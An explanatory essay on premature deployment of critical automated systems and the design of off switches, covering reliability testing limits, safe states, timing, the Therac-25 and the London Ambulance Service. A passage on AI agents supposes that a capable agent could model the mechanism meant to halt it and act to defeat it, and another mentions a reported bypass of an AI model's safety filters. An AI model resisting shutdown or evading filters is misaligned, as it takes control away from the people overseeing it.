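# Premature deployment of critical automated systems and the difficulty of building a reliable off switch

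## What is premature deployment, and what must an off switch do?

Premature deployment means putting a system into live use before there is evidence that it is dependable enough, given the harm it could do, or before there is a tested way to withdraw it. This matters most for mission-critical systems, whose failure stops an essential activity or endangers life, money or security on a large scale. Examples include flight controls, radiotherapy machines, trading software, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the networks that warn of nuclear attack and, increasingly, AI models that act through other software. An off switch is any way for people to make a running system stop acting, such as a red button, a power cut, a regulator's order or a revoked password.

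Premature deployment and off switches belong together because nobody can show in advance that a complex system is free of faults. Good evidence makes a bad failure less likely, and a working off switch limits the damage when one happens anyway. Lawmakers took up the problem long before computers. In 1893, the United States Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engine driver could control a train's speed, an example the law professor Oren Perez gives in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

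### Evidence and withdrawal

Whether a deployment is premature depends on how strong the evidence of dependability is relative to the possible harm, and on whether there is a tested way to withdraw the system.

*Functional Safety* (2003), an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for process plants, matches the proof required of automatic protection to the harm its failure could cause. It defines four safety integrity levels, and each higher level permits a smaller chance that the protection fails when needed. A designer who wants to rely on a component's past record must document an assessment showing that the record supports the new use.

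The same standard distinguishes hardware, which wears out at rates engineers can measure, from mistakes in a specification or program, which cause no failure until the wrong input arrives. IEC accepts that it is hard to put a statistical rate on such failures. A long clean record is therefore decent evidence about a valve, but it is decent evidence about a program only while the inputs stay much like the old ones. A system can also pass every verification test and still be unfit to deploy. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, separates verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

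The Boeing 737 MAX failed the test of evidence, but the fleet as a whole passed the test of withdrawal. After two crashes, which investigators later traced to a design flaw involving its automated flight controls, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and allowed planes already in the air to fly only to their next planned landing. China had acted on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March. As Perez points out, the American order took a whole class of automated systems out of service before anyone had determined the cause. But a grounding order can't help a crew whose aircraft is already diving, so a test of withdrawal has to cover every level where harm can start, which here means the single flight as well as the fleet.

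The reverse case is easier to imagine than to document. In a variant of one of Perez's scenarios, an AI system allocates electricity in a country that gets most of its drinking water from desalination. The system has a clean ten-year record, but the desalination plants can't run without it and need days to restart. It passes on evidence but fails on withdrawal because the country has no fallback, meaning an older, simpler or manual way of doing the work that someone has kept ready.

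Real cases can be less clear than either. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model with filters that diverted requests on dangerous subjects to a weaker one. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, citing a demonstrated way round the filters. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it could comply only by cutting everybody off. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

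### The words for stopping

People use "off switch" for several devices that do different jobs. The simplest is what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, calls a panic button, which stops a device quickly, perhaps by cutting its power. She writes that the button must be within reach and that operators need training to react quickly to something they did not expect.

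An override leaves the system running but replaces or cancels one of its decisions, as when a bank clerk reverses an automatic refusal of a loan. In plant safety, the word means nearly the opposite. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* defines an override as a bypass that disables all or part of the protection.

An interlock automatically prevents a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds. For example, one interlock keeps a car from starting unless the automatic gearbox is in PARK, and another uses a light curtain to shut off a robot when someone comes near. Leveson uses the term for devices that prevent an event, either entirely or under some condition, and for devices that make events happen in the right order.

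An abort stops one operation and switches to a prepared alternative. For example, a pilot whose landing approach is unstable should "go around", which means climbing away and trying again. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in the required go-around. An operation may also reach a point after which it can no longer be aborted and the crew can only try to limit the damage.

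An automatic shutdown needs no person to trigger it. A sensor detects an unsafe condition such as overspeed or high temperature, a logic unit determines that it has crossed a limit, and a final element acts, for instance by opening a relief valve or removing power from a motor. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, warns that even a design of this kind with a second, self-checking switch-off has only a certain probability of being available when needed.

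Writers on automation distinguish a human "in" the loop from a human "on" the loop. In the stricter usage, a system with a human in the loop waits for that person's approval before each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person watches and may step in. The difference matters when the person is slow to respond, because a system with a human on the loop keeps acting in the meantime. Perez quotes a looser legal definition, under which anyone able to intervene in an individual decision counts as "in" the loop.

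### What the system stops into

Stopping a system is useful only if it ends up in a harmless condition, which engineers call a safe state. Some systems cannot reach one immediately. IEC notes that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. An airliner is safe with everything off when parked at a gate, but not at cruising height. Leveson gives the harder case of aircraft too unstable for any pilot to fly manually, which therefore carry analogue backups with fewer functions.

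A fail-safe system goes to a harmless condition when a part fails or a signal is lost. Air pressure holds a train's air brakes off, so the brakes come on if the air line breaks. If the cable to an old railway semaphore snaps, the arm falls to the stop position. Written rules can follow the same principle. Railway guards laid small explosive charges on the track to warn a following train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, a driver who ran over one had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal. A fail-deadly system carries out its harmful action when a part fails or contact is lost, like a bomb that explodes when someone cuts its wire.

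Tight coupling and common-cause failure can also defeat a stop that seems well designed. In a tightly coupled system, the parts are linked so closely that a fault in one spreads before people can step in. Leveson warns that computers tend to increase coupling unless designers are very careful. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several supposedly independent protections together. A stop command that travels over the same network as the runaway system could fail this way. Leveson advises making a monitor independent of the thing it monitors, but she concedes that this is difficult, because checking usually requires access to the information being checked, which creates a chance of corrupting it.

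### The timing condition

A protection system, on Leveson's account, requires a safe state to move to and enough time between detecting the hazard and suffering the loss. The requirement about time can be written as an inequality:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to settle < time until harm is irreversible**

"Settle" is the time between the stop taking effect and the danger ending. For example, a belt coasts after it is stopped, and a hot vessel stays hot for a while.

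Suppose a conveyor injures a worker 3 seconds after catching his sleeve. A colleague needs 2 seconds to notice and decide and 1.5 seconds to reach the button, and the belt takes another 0.8 seconds to halt. The total is 4.3 seconds, which is too late. A better brake wouldn't prevent the injury, because the colleague's response alone takes 3.5 seconds. A guard interlock that senses the sleeve and cuts the drive in 0.05 seconds would prevent it, since the belt would halt after 0.85 seconds even with the same 0.8 seconds of coasting. The button is still useful for hazards that develop more slowly, but it can't be the protection against this one.

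Industrial safety engineers use the term "process safety time" for something close to the right-hand side of the inequality. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The protection must be fast enough under worst-case conditions. The second edition of IEC 61511, the plant standard, introduced the term. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the standard treats process safety time as a property of the process only, so a faster sensor does not lengthen it. The response must also allow for lag in the process, such as the time a vessel takes to cool. Car makers use a similar quantity, the fault tolerant time interval, and Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* calls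 it unfortunate that the standards could not settle on one set of terms.

Sources disagree about when the clock starts. Under the formal definition, it starts at the initial failure. The safety consultant Harvey Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it at the trip point, the reading at which the protection is supposed to react, because the moment of the initial failure may be impossible to identify. His choice is more cautious for a designer because it doesn't count the time a process spends drifting towards the limit as time available to respond. But it assumes that the sensor measures the right quantity.

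Dearden's condition has the same form as the inequality above. The response times of the sensor, logic and final element must add up to less than the process safety time, after a deduction for error in the trip setting. He insists on using the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service period, because valves foul and seals degrade. The industry's usual rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the available time. Dearden calls this rule somewhat arbitrary and shows that, over ten years, it allows for the response time to increase by 10% of its original value each year. He finds that rate disconcertingly high, and suggests 0.5% for parts with no reason to slow down and 2% for valves on clean duty.

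The conveyor shows why the margin matters. If the colleague already has his hand on the button, the total falls to 2.8 seconds, just under the 3-second limit. If the belt's stopping time then grows each year by 10% of its original value, the remaining 0.2 seconds will be gone in two and a half years, and nobody will know unless somebody times the belt. The interlock takes 0.85 seconds, so it would easily pass the half-time rule.

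Process safety time ends at the hazardous event, whereas the limit here is the point at which harm becomes irreversible. For software, the two can be far apart in time. A mistaken email can't be recalled almost as soon as it is sent. A mistaken share sale may be reversible, but in Perez's scenario of an AI agent that liquidates its owner's portfolio, unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. If an action can really be undone, the limit is later and a human may have time to act.

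### What any stop requires

Besides enough time, a stop needs four things, according to Perez: a technical means of stopping ("technical affordances"), someone with the authority to use it ("interruption authority"), a signal that justifies using it ("epistemic triggers"), and people whose knowledge counts in judging that signal ("epistemic standing"). The last is the least obvious. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and gave the qualified operator in charge the power to order one. Before that, workers who saw the danger could legally refuse dangerous work but had no guaranteed say in whether the unit kept running.

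People can also receive a warning without recognizing it as one. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure, which the operators attributed to a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Perez then sorts stops into four kinds, according to how these requirements change with the technology.

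| Kind of stop | Typical case | Technical means | Who may stop it | Signal | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | A button; stopping is generally safe | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Sequenced | Process plant | Staged shutdown; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
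| Networked | Railway | Alarms, brakes and signals that staff must coordinate | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Rules specific to each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
| Distributed | AI agents | Several partial stops; halting one may leave the rest running | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part | Largely the firm's own judgement | Divided, with no legal means of combining it |

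He does not intend a strict ladder. The plant and the railway are hard in different places, and real systems mix the kinds.

Even a simple stop button can fail when it meets every requirement. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The button was marked, anyone could press it and the danger was obvious, but nobody stopped the escalator until a transit employee did at 5:21. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. One case proves little about such campaigns, but it suggests that Perez's four requirements, though necessary, are not sufficient, because someone must also act.

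Stopping one train changes what the trains around it can safely do, so a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. This design is sensible, but passengers may not know about it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke from a motor filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track.

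The distributed stop is the newest of the four. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts through software that turns its output into actions. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the message. Whatever the model produces, people can therefore halt an agent with ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. But an agent may hold credentials for several services with different owners, and after one service cuts it off, tasks it has already scheduled elsewhere can keep running. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable agent could model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it, a difficulty the older machines don't present. A train, for example, resists stopping only through its momentum.

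## Why are complex systems put into service before they are proven?

Nobody can test a complex program long enough to prove it safe for the most dangerous jobs, so anyone who puts one into service relies on weaker evidence. Deadlines, competition and money already spent can then lead people to launch it before even that evidence supports doing so.

### How much testing is enough?

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) treats a program's failures as random events with a constant average rate, because the inputs that expose its faults arrive unpredictably. If that rate is λ failures per hour, the chance that the program runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn).

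A tester who has seen n clean hours can't conclude that λ is zero, only that it is probably not large. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance:

**e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n**

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3 per 1,000 hours.

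Civil aviation asks for far better. Its most quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not find the number unreasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The trouble is the time it takes to demonstrate the rate:

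| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the test inputs resemble the ones the program will receive in use, someone notices every failure, and nobody changes the program. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. Strictly, then, testing has to start again after every update. If a company updates its software weekly, no copy runs the same version for more than 168 hours.

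Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Programmers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

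Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior belief with test results, to examine whether experience with similar products could make up for limited testing. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, he would have to watch it run for a billion hours first. If he can test it for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million, he must more or less believe before the test begins that it will run that long.

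### What copies, voting and proof can add

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, as the last column of the table shows, but only if the copies receive different and realistic inputs, since copies fed the same data just repeat the same test. A fault that appears only after months without a restart won't show up in copies that each run for a day. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. In practice, the only way to get thousands of copies running on real inputs is often to sell them, which means customers do the testing.

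A different approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli show that if the failures aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

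John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and the experimenters rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. One reason is that some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Several versions are still better than one, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Testers also cannot measure the rate of joint failures when it is very low. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures.

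Mathematical proof avoids the statistics, but it only verifies a program against its specification. It can't show that the specification, or its account of the program's surroundings, is right. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that proof tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator, and the program that judges the test results, could be trusted.

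The limits are less severe for a protection system that acts only occasionally. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Suppose a plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year, and the shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tr demands without a failure would support that figure, and running them at one a minute would take three weeks. The shutdown would then fail in a real emergency about once in 10,000 years, or 90 million hours. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing the plant's main control software. The calculation holds only if whatever upsets the plant doesn't also disable the shutdown, which is a strong reason to keep the off switch simple and separate.

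Regulators have had to approve systems without this kind of proof. The guidance for civil aircraft software that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in 1993 asked for good engineering practice rather than setting a numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters trusted no method of estimating them. *Design for Validation* cites the Airbus A320, which depended on digital flight controls, as an early result of this policy. It calls that reliance premature and quotes a senior British regulator who admitted that his agency could not fully verify the software it had certified. The A320 family went on to become one of the most widely flown in the world, but regulators did not have that experience to draw on when they certified the aircraft.

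### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to destroy missiles in flight with weapons on the ground and in orbit. Its software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on military aircraft software, sat on the panel advising on this software. He resigned on 28 June 1985, and the essays he submitted with his resignation appeared as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

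Parnas argued that nobody could ever be confident that the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative would work. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about targets and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. Nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive, or how much computing the battle would require, so engineers couldn't check that the program would meet its deadlines in the worst case. They couldn't test it realistically either, and the war might last about an hour, which left no time for repairs. He gave this last point particular weight because, in his experience, military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

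The rest of the panel replied that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They accepted that software had fairly rigid limits of complexity and reliability, and that nothing short of a war could test the whole system. But they thought a different design could make the task manageable. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the controlling software as something to add later, at less than 5% of the cost. The panel preferred loosely connected groups of satellites that acted mostly on local information. Tight coordination, such as stopping two weapons from firing at one target, improved performance by only about 20% in certain cases. Without tight coordination, engineers could test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this to estimating the result of a large missile attack in proportion to test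 results, such as 16 hits in 20 tests. Other supporters of SDI expected a determined effort to produce whatever new testing methods the system needed.

The comparison with missiles is the argument's weak point. One missile's breakdown doesn't usually cause another's, but satellite groups running the same program would share its faults, so a decoy that fooled one group could fool them all. Loose coordination removes many dangerous interactions but still leaves the system open to a common-cause failure.

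The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas judged the software against the President's goal, which required trusting it enough to give up nuclear deterrence. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect and saw value in making a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. Parnas's argument is more convincing by the President's standard, but the panel's design was at least reasonable to research by its own lower standard.

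Some of Parnas's premises apply well beyond missile defence. Any system that faces an intelligent opponent, from a bank's fraud filter to a public AI model, will meet inputs designed to defeat it, so a clean test record soon goes out of date. His point about size applies to most large software, because separate teams keep changing the parts. Fewer systems lack a realistic test. Nuclear warning systems and severe reactor accidents can't be tested realistically, but a hospital can fire a radiotherapy machine at a dummy, and a trading firm can replay last month's market. Whether there is time for repairs depends on how fast the harm grows. A company can correct a billing program after its first mistakes, but it has no time to repair a program that can bankrupt it in an hour.

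### When every part works and the system fails

Testing the parts thoroughly doesn't solve the problem either. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which was meant to touch down with its engines firing. Leveson (2019) explains in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the landing legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft fell to the surface. Investigators had no data from the descent, so this is only the most probable cause. In this account, the legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had missed how the two would interact.

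In Leveson's second example, a US Navy pilot on a ferry flight carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the aircraft fired a live missile instead.

Engineers can safely add up the results of separate tests only if each part behaves in the system as it did alone and there are no feedback loops or other indirect effects between parts. Large software systems rarely meet these conditions. The number of combinations also makes testing difficult, since 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Some combinations occur only under heavy load. The Eastport panel noted that operating systems can seem to work perfectly under light loads and then fail when heavier ones produce an unexpected pattern of delays.

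### Pressure to launch

If a system can't be proven correct, someone has to decide when to stop looking for faults. According to Parnas, companies ordinarily release software when the rate of new errors falls to a level that management considers acceptable. That level depends partly on the deadline. A missed deadline is visible, and the manager responsible faces the consequences immediately, but a rare fault may never appear, or may appear after he has moved on and injure someone else.

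Two competing firms might both prefer another year of testing, but if each expects to lose its customers by waiting alone, both will launch. AI developers face this pressure too. Money already spent also pushes firms to launch. They can't recover it, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but cancelling a project turns the spending into an official loss, while launching keeps open the hope of success. In *Kode Vicious Plays in Traffic* (2020), an opinion column about software in cars, the programmer George Neville-Neil, writing as Kode Vicious, blames marketing, accounting and management. He complains that accountants would rather run every signal over one pair of wires than pay for a separate line to the brakes.

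Sometimes a critical system enters service without anyone deciding to take a risk. Littlewood and Strigini observe that some critical uses of computers began before anyone clearly saw the danger, so nobody set a special requirement for them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the joints of shuttle booster rockets, although the design allowed for none. They analysed each case, decided that enough margin remained and recorded the risk as acceptable through the proper procedures. As shuttles kept returning safely, more damage came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. On her account, the people involved mostly followed their organisation's rules, which makes the process harder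 to spot than misconduct.

The testing arithmetic helps explain why the process is so persuasive. A shortcut that causes disaster once in 100 uses has an 82% chance of getting through its first 20 without incident. Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful shuttle missions. For someone who knows only that n trials have all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next one succeeds as (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 24 successes, the chance of failure is therefore 1 in 26. Even this estimate treats all launches as alike, and Challenger's last took place in colder weather than any before it.

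### Are accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that operators can't foresee or understand at the time, and if the system is also tightly coupled, the faults spread too fast for operators to catch up. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires central control and instant obedience, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity. He thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

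A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. The group found leaders who put safety first, people who checked each other's work, constant training and authority that moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a danger can and must halt flight operations. Kuhn's (1997) study of failures in the US telephone network offers some support, as it found that human intervention was one key to the network's reliability.

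Supporters of either theory can explain away awkward cases. A follower of Perrow can say that a safe organisation has been lucky so far, and his opponents can say that any organisation with a disaster was never highly reliable. Scott Sagan later tried to test the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. Even if the high-reliability research is right, it gives little reason to expect a new system to be safe. Aircraft carrier crews learned their routines over decades, with equipment that changed slowly and past accidents to learn from, whereas an organisation launching something new hasn't had that practice.

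Leveson's evidence suggests that Perrow treated complexity as more fixed than it is. She credits the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to simple mechanical safeguards and very conservative engineering. She also says that the space shuttle's onboard software, though complex for its time, had very few errors in flight. In her view, much of the complexity in newer systems is unnecessary. If she is right, designers can avoid some of the accidents Perrow described by building simpler systems, although they may have to give up functions that customers or commanders want.

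### The case for deploying early

Delaying a system can also harm people. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, and that it could operate in situations where a surgeon can't. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also describes great potential for software to improve safety, but finds that some certification schemes are ineffective or even counterproductive. A regulator who delays a useful system to complete such a scheme may allow avoidable deaths without gaining much assurance. Some faults will appear only once the system is in use, however long the delay.

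A made-up example shows how much the case for launching early depends on being able to withdraw the system. Suppose a manual process kills 10 people a year. A new automated one has an 80% chance of being sound and killing 4 a year, and a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw and killing 50. If people wait two years for better evidence, 20 people die in the meantime. If they launch now and can't reverse the decision, the expected number of deaths over the same period is 26, so waiting is better. But if they can detect the flaw and return to the manual process within three months, the expected number falls to about 12. Launching early is then defensible, but only because the system can be switched off and the manual process still works.

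This reasoning is strongest where existing practice is already bad. Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about replacing a component in a system that already meets its safety target, since the change may add a risk that nobody can measure. In 2011 they suggested setting a less demanding requirement for some systems when they first enter service. They also suggested treating this choice openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which is more honest than claiming that tests have shown something they could not.

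A small trial also supports less expansion than people tend to assume. If 100 machines run for a year without a failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as 3 a year across the group, the upper 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three. At that rate, 10,000 machines would have 300 failures a year.

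## What happened when civil systems went live too early?

A radiotherapy machine, an ambulance dispatch system, a share-trading program and an airliner all went live with faults that their makers or owners could have found beforehand. People had some way of stopping each one, but investigations found that this wasn't enough, for reasons that differed from case to case.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer, using an electron beam for shallow tumours and X-rays for deeper ones. To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

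Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, which one person had written over several years. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would, by the rule of three, only have ruled out rates above about one failure in 900 hours.

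The rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required AECL to show only that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale.

The machine had emergency switches and could also stop itself in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause" let the operator resume treatment by pressing one key, "P" for proceed, up to five times. The error messages were mostly a word or a number that the operator's manual didn't explain, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator later testified that she had stopped paying much attention to malfunctions. She believed an overdose was virtually impossible because her instructors had told her there were "so many safety mechanisms."

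In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, became the second person known to have received an overdose from the machine. It shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed "P". This repeated until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a normal single treatment is about 200.

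The accident that investigators understand best happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then went back and corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, one part of the software missed a correction made during that time. It kept the beam settings for X-rays while another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

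An automatic shutoff worked at Tyler, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. No one watching the console could have reacted in time to prevent the first overdose. The operator could have prevented the second, but the display gave her good reason to continue.

AECL's responses made it harder for hospitals to recognise the danger. After Hamilton, it blamed a faulty position switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, hospital staff considered her heating pad as a cause. They found it hard to suspect the machine, partly because of AECL's safety claim, and AECL then told them an overdose was impossible.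 Canada's radiation regulator had asked the company in November to turn the pauses into full suspensions, but AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the Tyler fault either. The hospital put the machine back into service, and on 11 April it gave another patient a fatal overdose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took it out of service immediately. He and the operator eventually reproduced the error by repeating her keystrokes quickly enough. AECL's engineers managed it only after he explained that speed mattered. The company then wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or the hazard.

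In January 1987 a different programming fault caused another overdose at Yakima. An AECL manager said that changes the company had designed after the Tyler overdoses, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. In February the American and Canadian authorities told hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, 20 months after the first of the six known overdoses. Three of the six patients died of their injuries or related complications.

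The Therac-20 is unusually good evidence about interlocks because it contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. He traced the problem to the unusual ways students edited their entries. The error was only a nuisance on this machine because protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. AECL eventually redesigned the Therac-25 and added hardware safeguards to it as well. But thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

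Fixing the Therac-25's two known errors would not have been enough. Leveson and Turner consider the case unusual because coding errors contributed to it. They attribute most computer-related accidents to omissions or mistakes in what designers ask the software to do. The London ambulance failure is closer to that pattern.

### The London Ambulance Service

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Staff wrote the details on paper forms, a conveyor belt carried the forms across the control room, and allocators decided which ambulance to send. Management wanted a computer to choose the ambulance for most calls and send its crew the instructions, which was more of the work than any British emergency service had automated before.

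The London Ambulance Service's earlier attempt to computerise dispatching ended in 1990, after load tests showed that the system couldn't cope. The replacement had less time for testing. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made system and considerably more for a new one. Management ordered a new system in August 1991 and demanded it by 8 January 1992. The winning consortium bid about £700,000 less than the next-lowest bidder, and its small software company had never built a dispatch system.

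The service missed the January deadline and introduced the system in parts over the next nine months. Staff took calls on the computer but kept printed copies, and human allocators could correct its suggestions. At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, management switched the whole city to automatic allocation and removed the paper backup. It also rearranged the control room, so staff sat in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues who had usually helped them solve problems.

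Of 1,513 problems reported during development, 81 were still open that morning. Two were classed as faults that would prevent the system from working in real operation until fixed, and another 44 would reduce the quality of service to patients. Nobody had tested the whole system under a full load.

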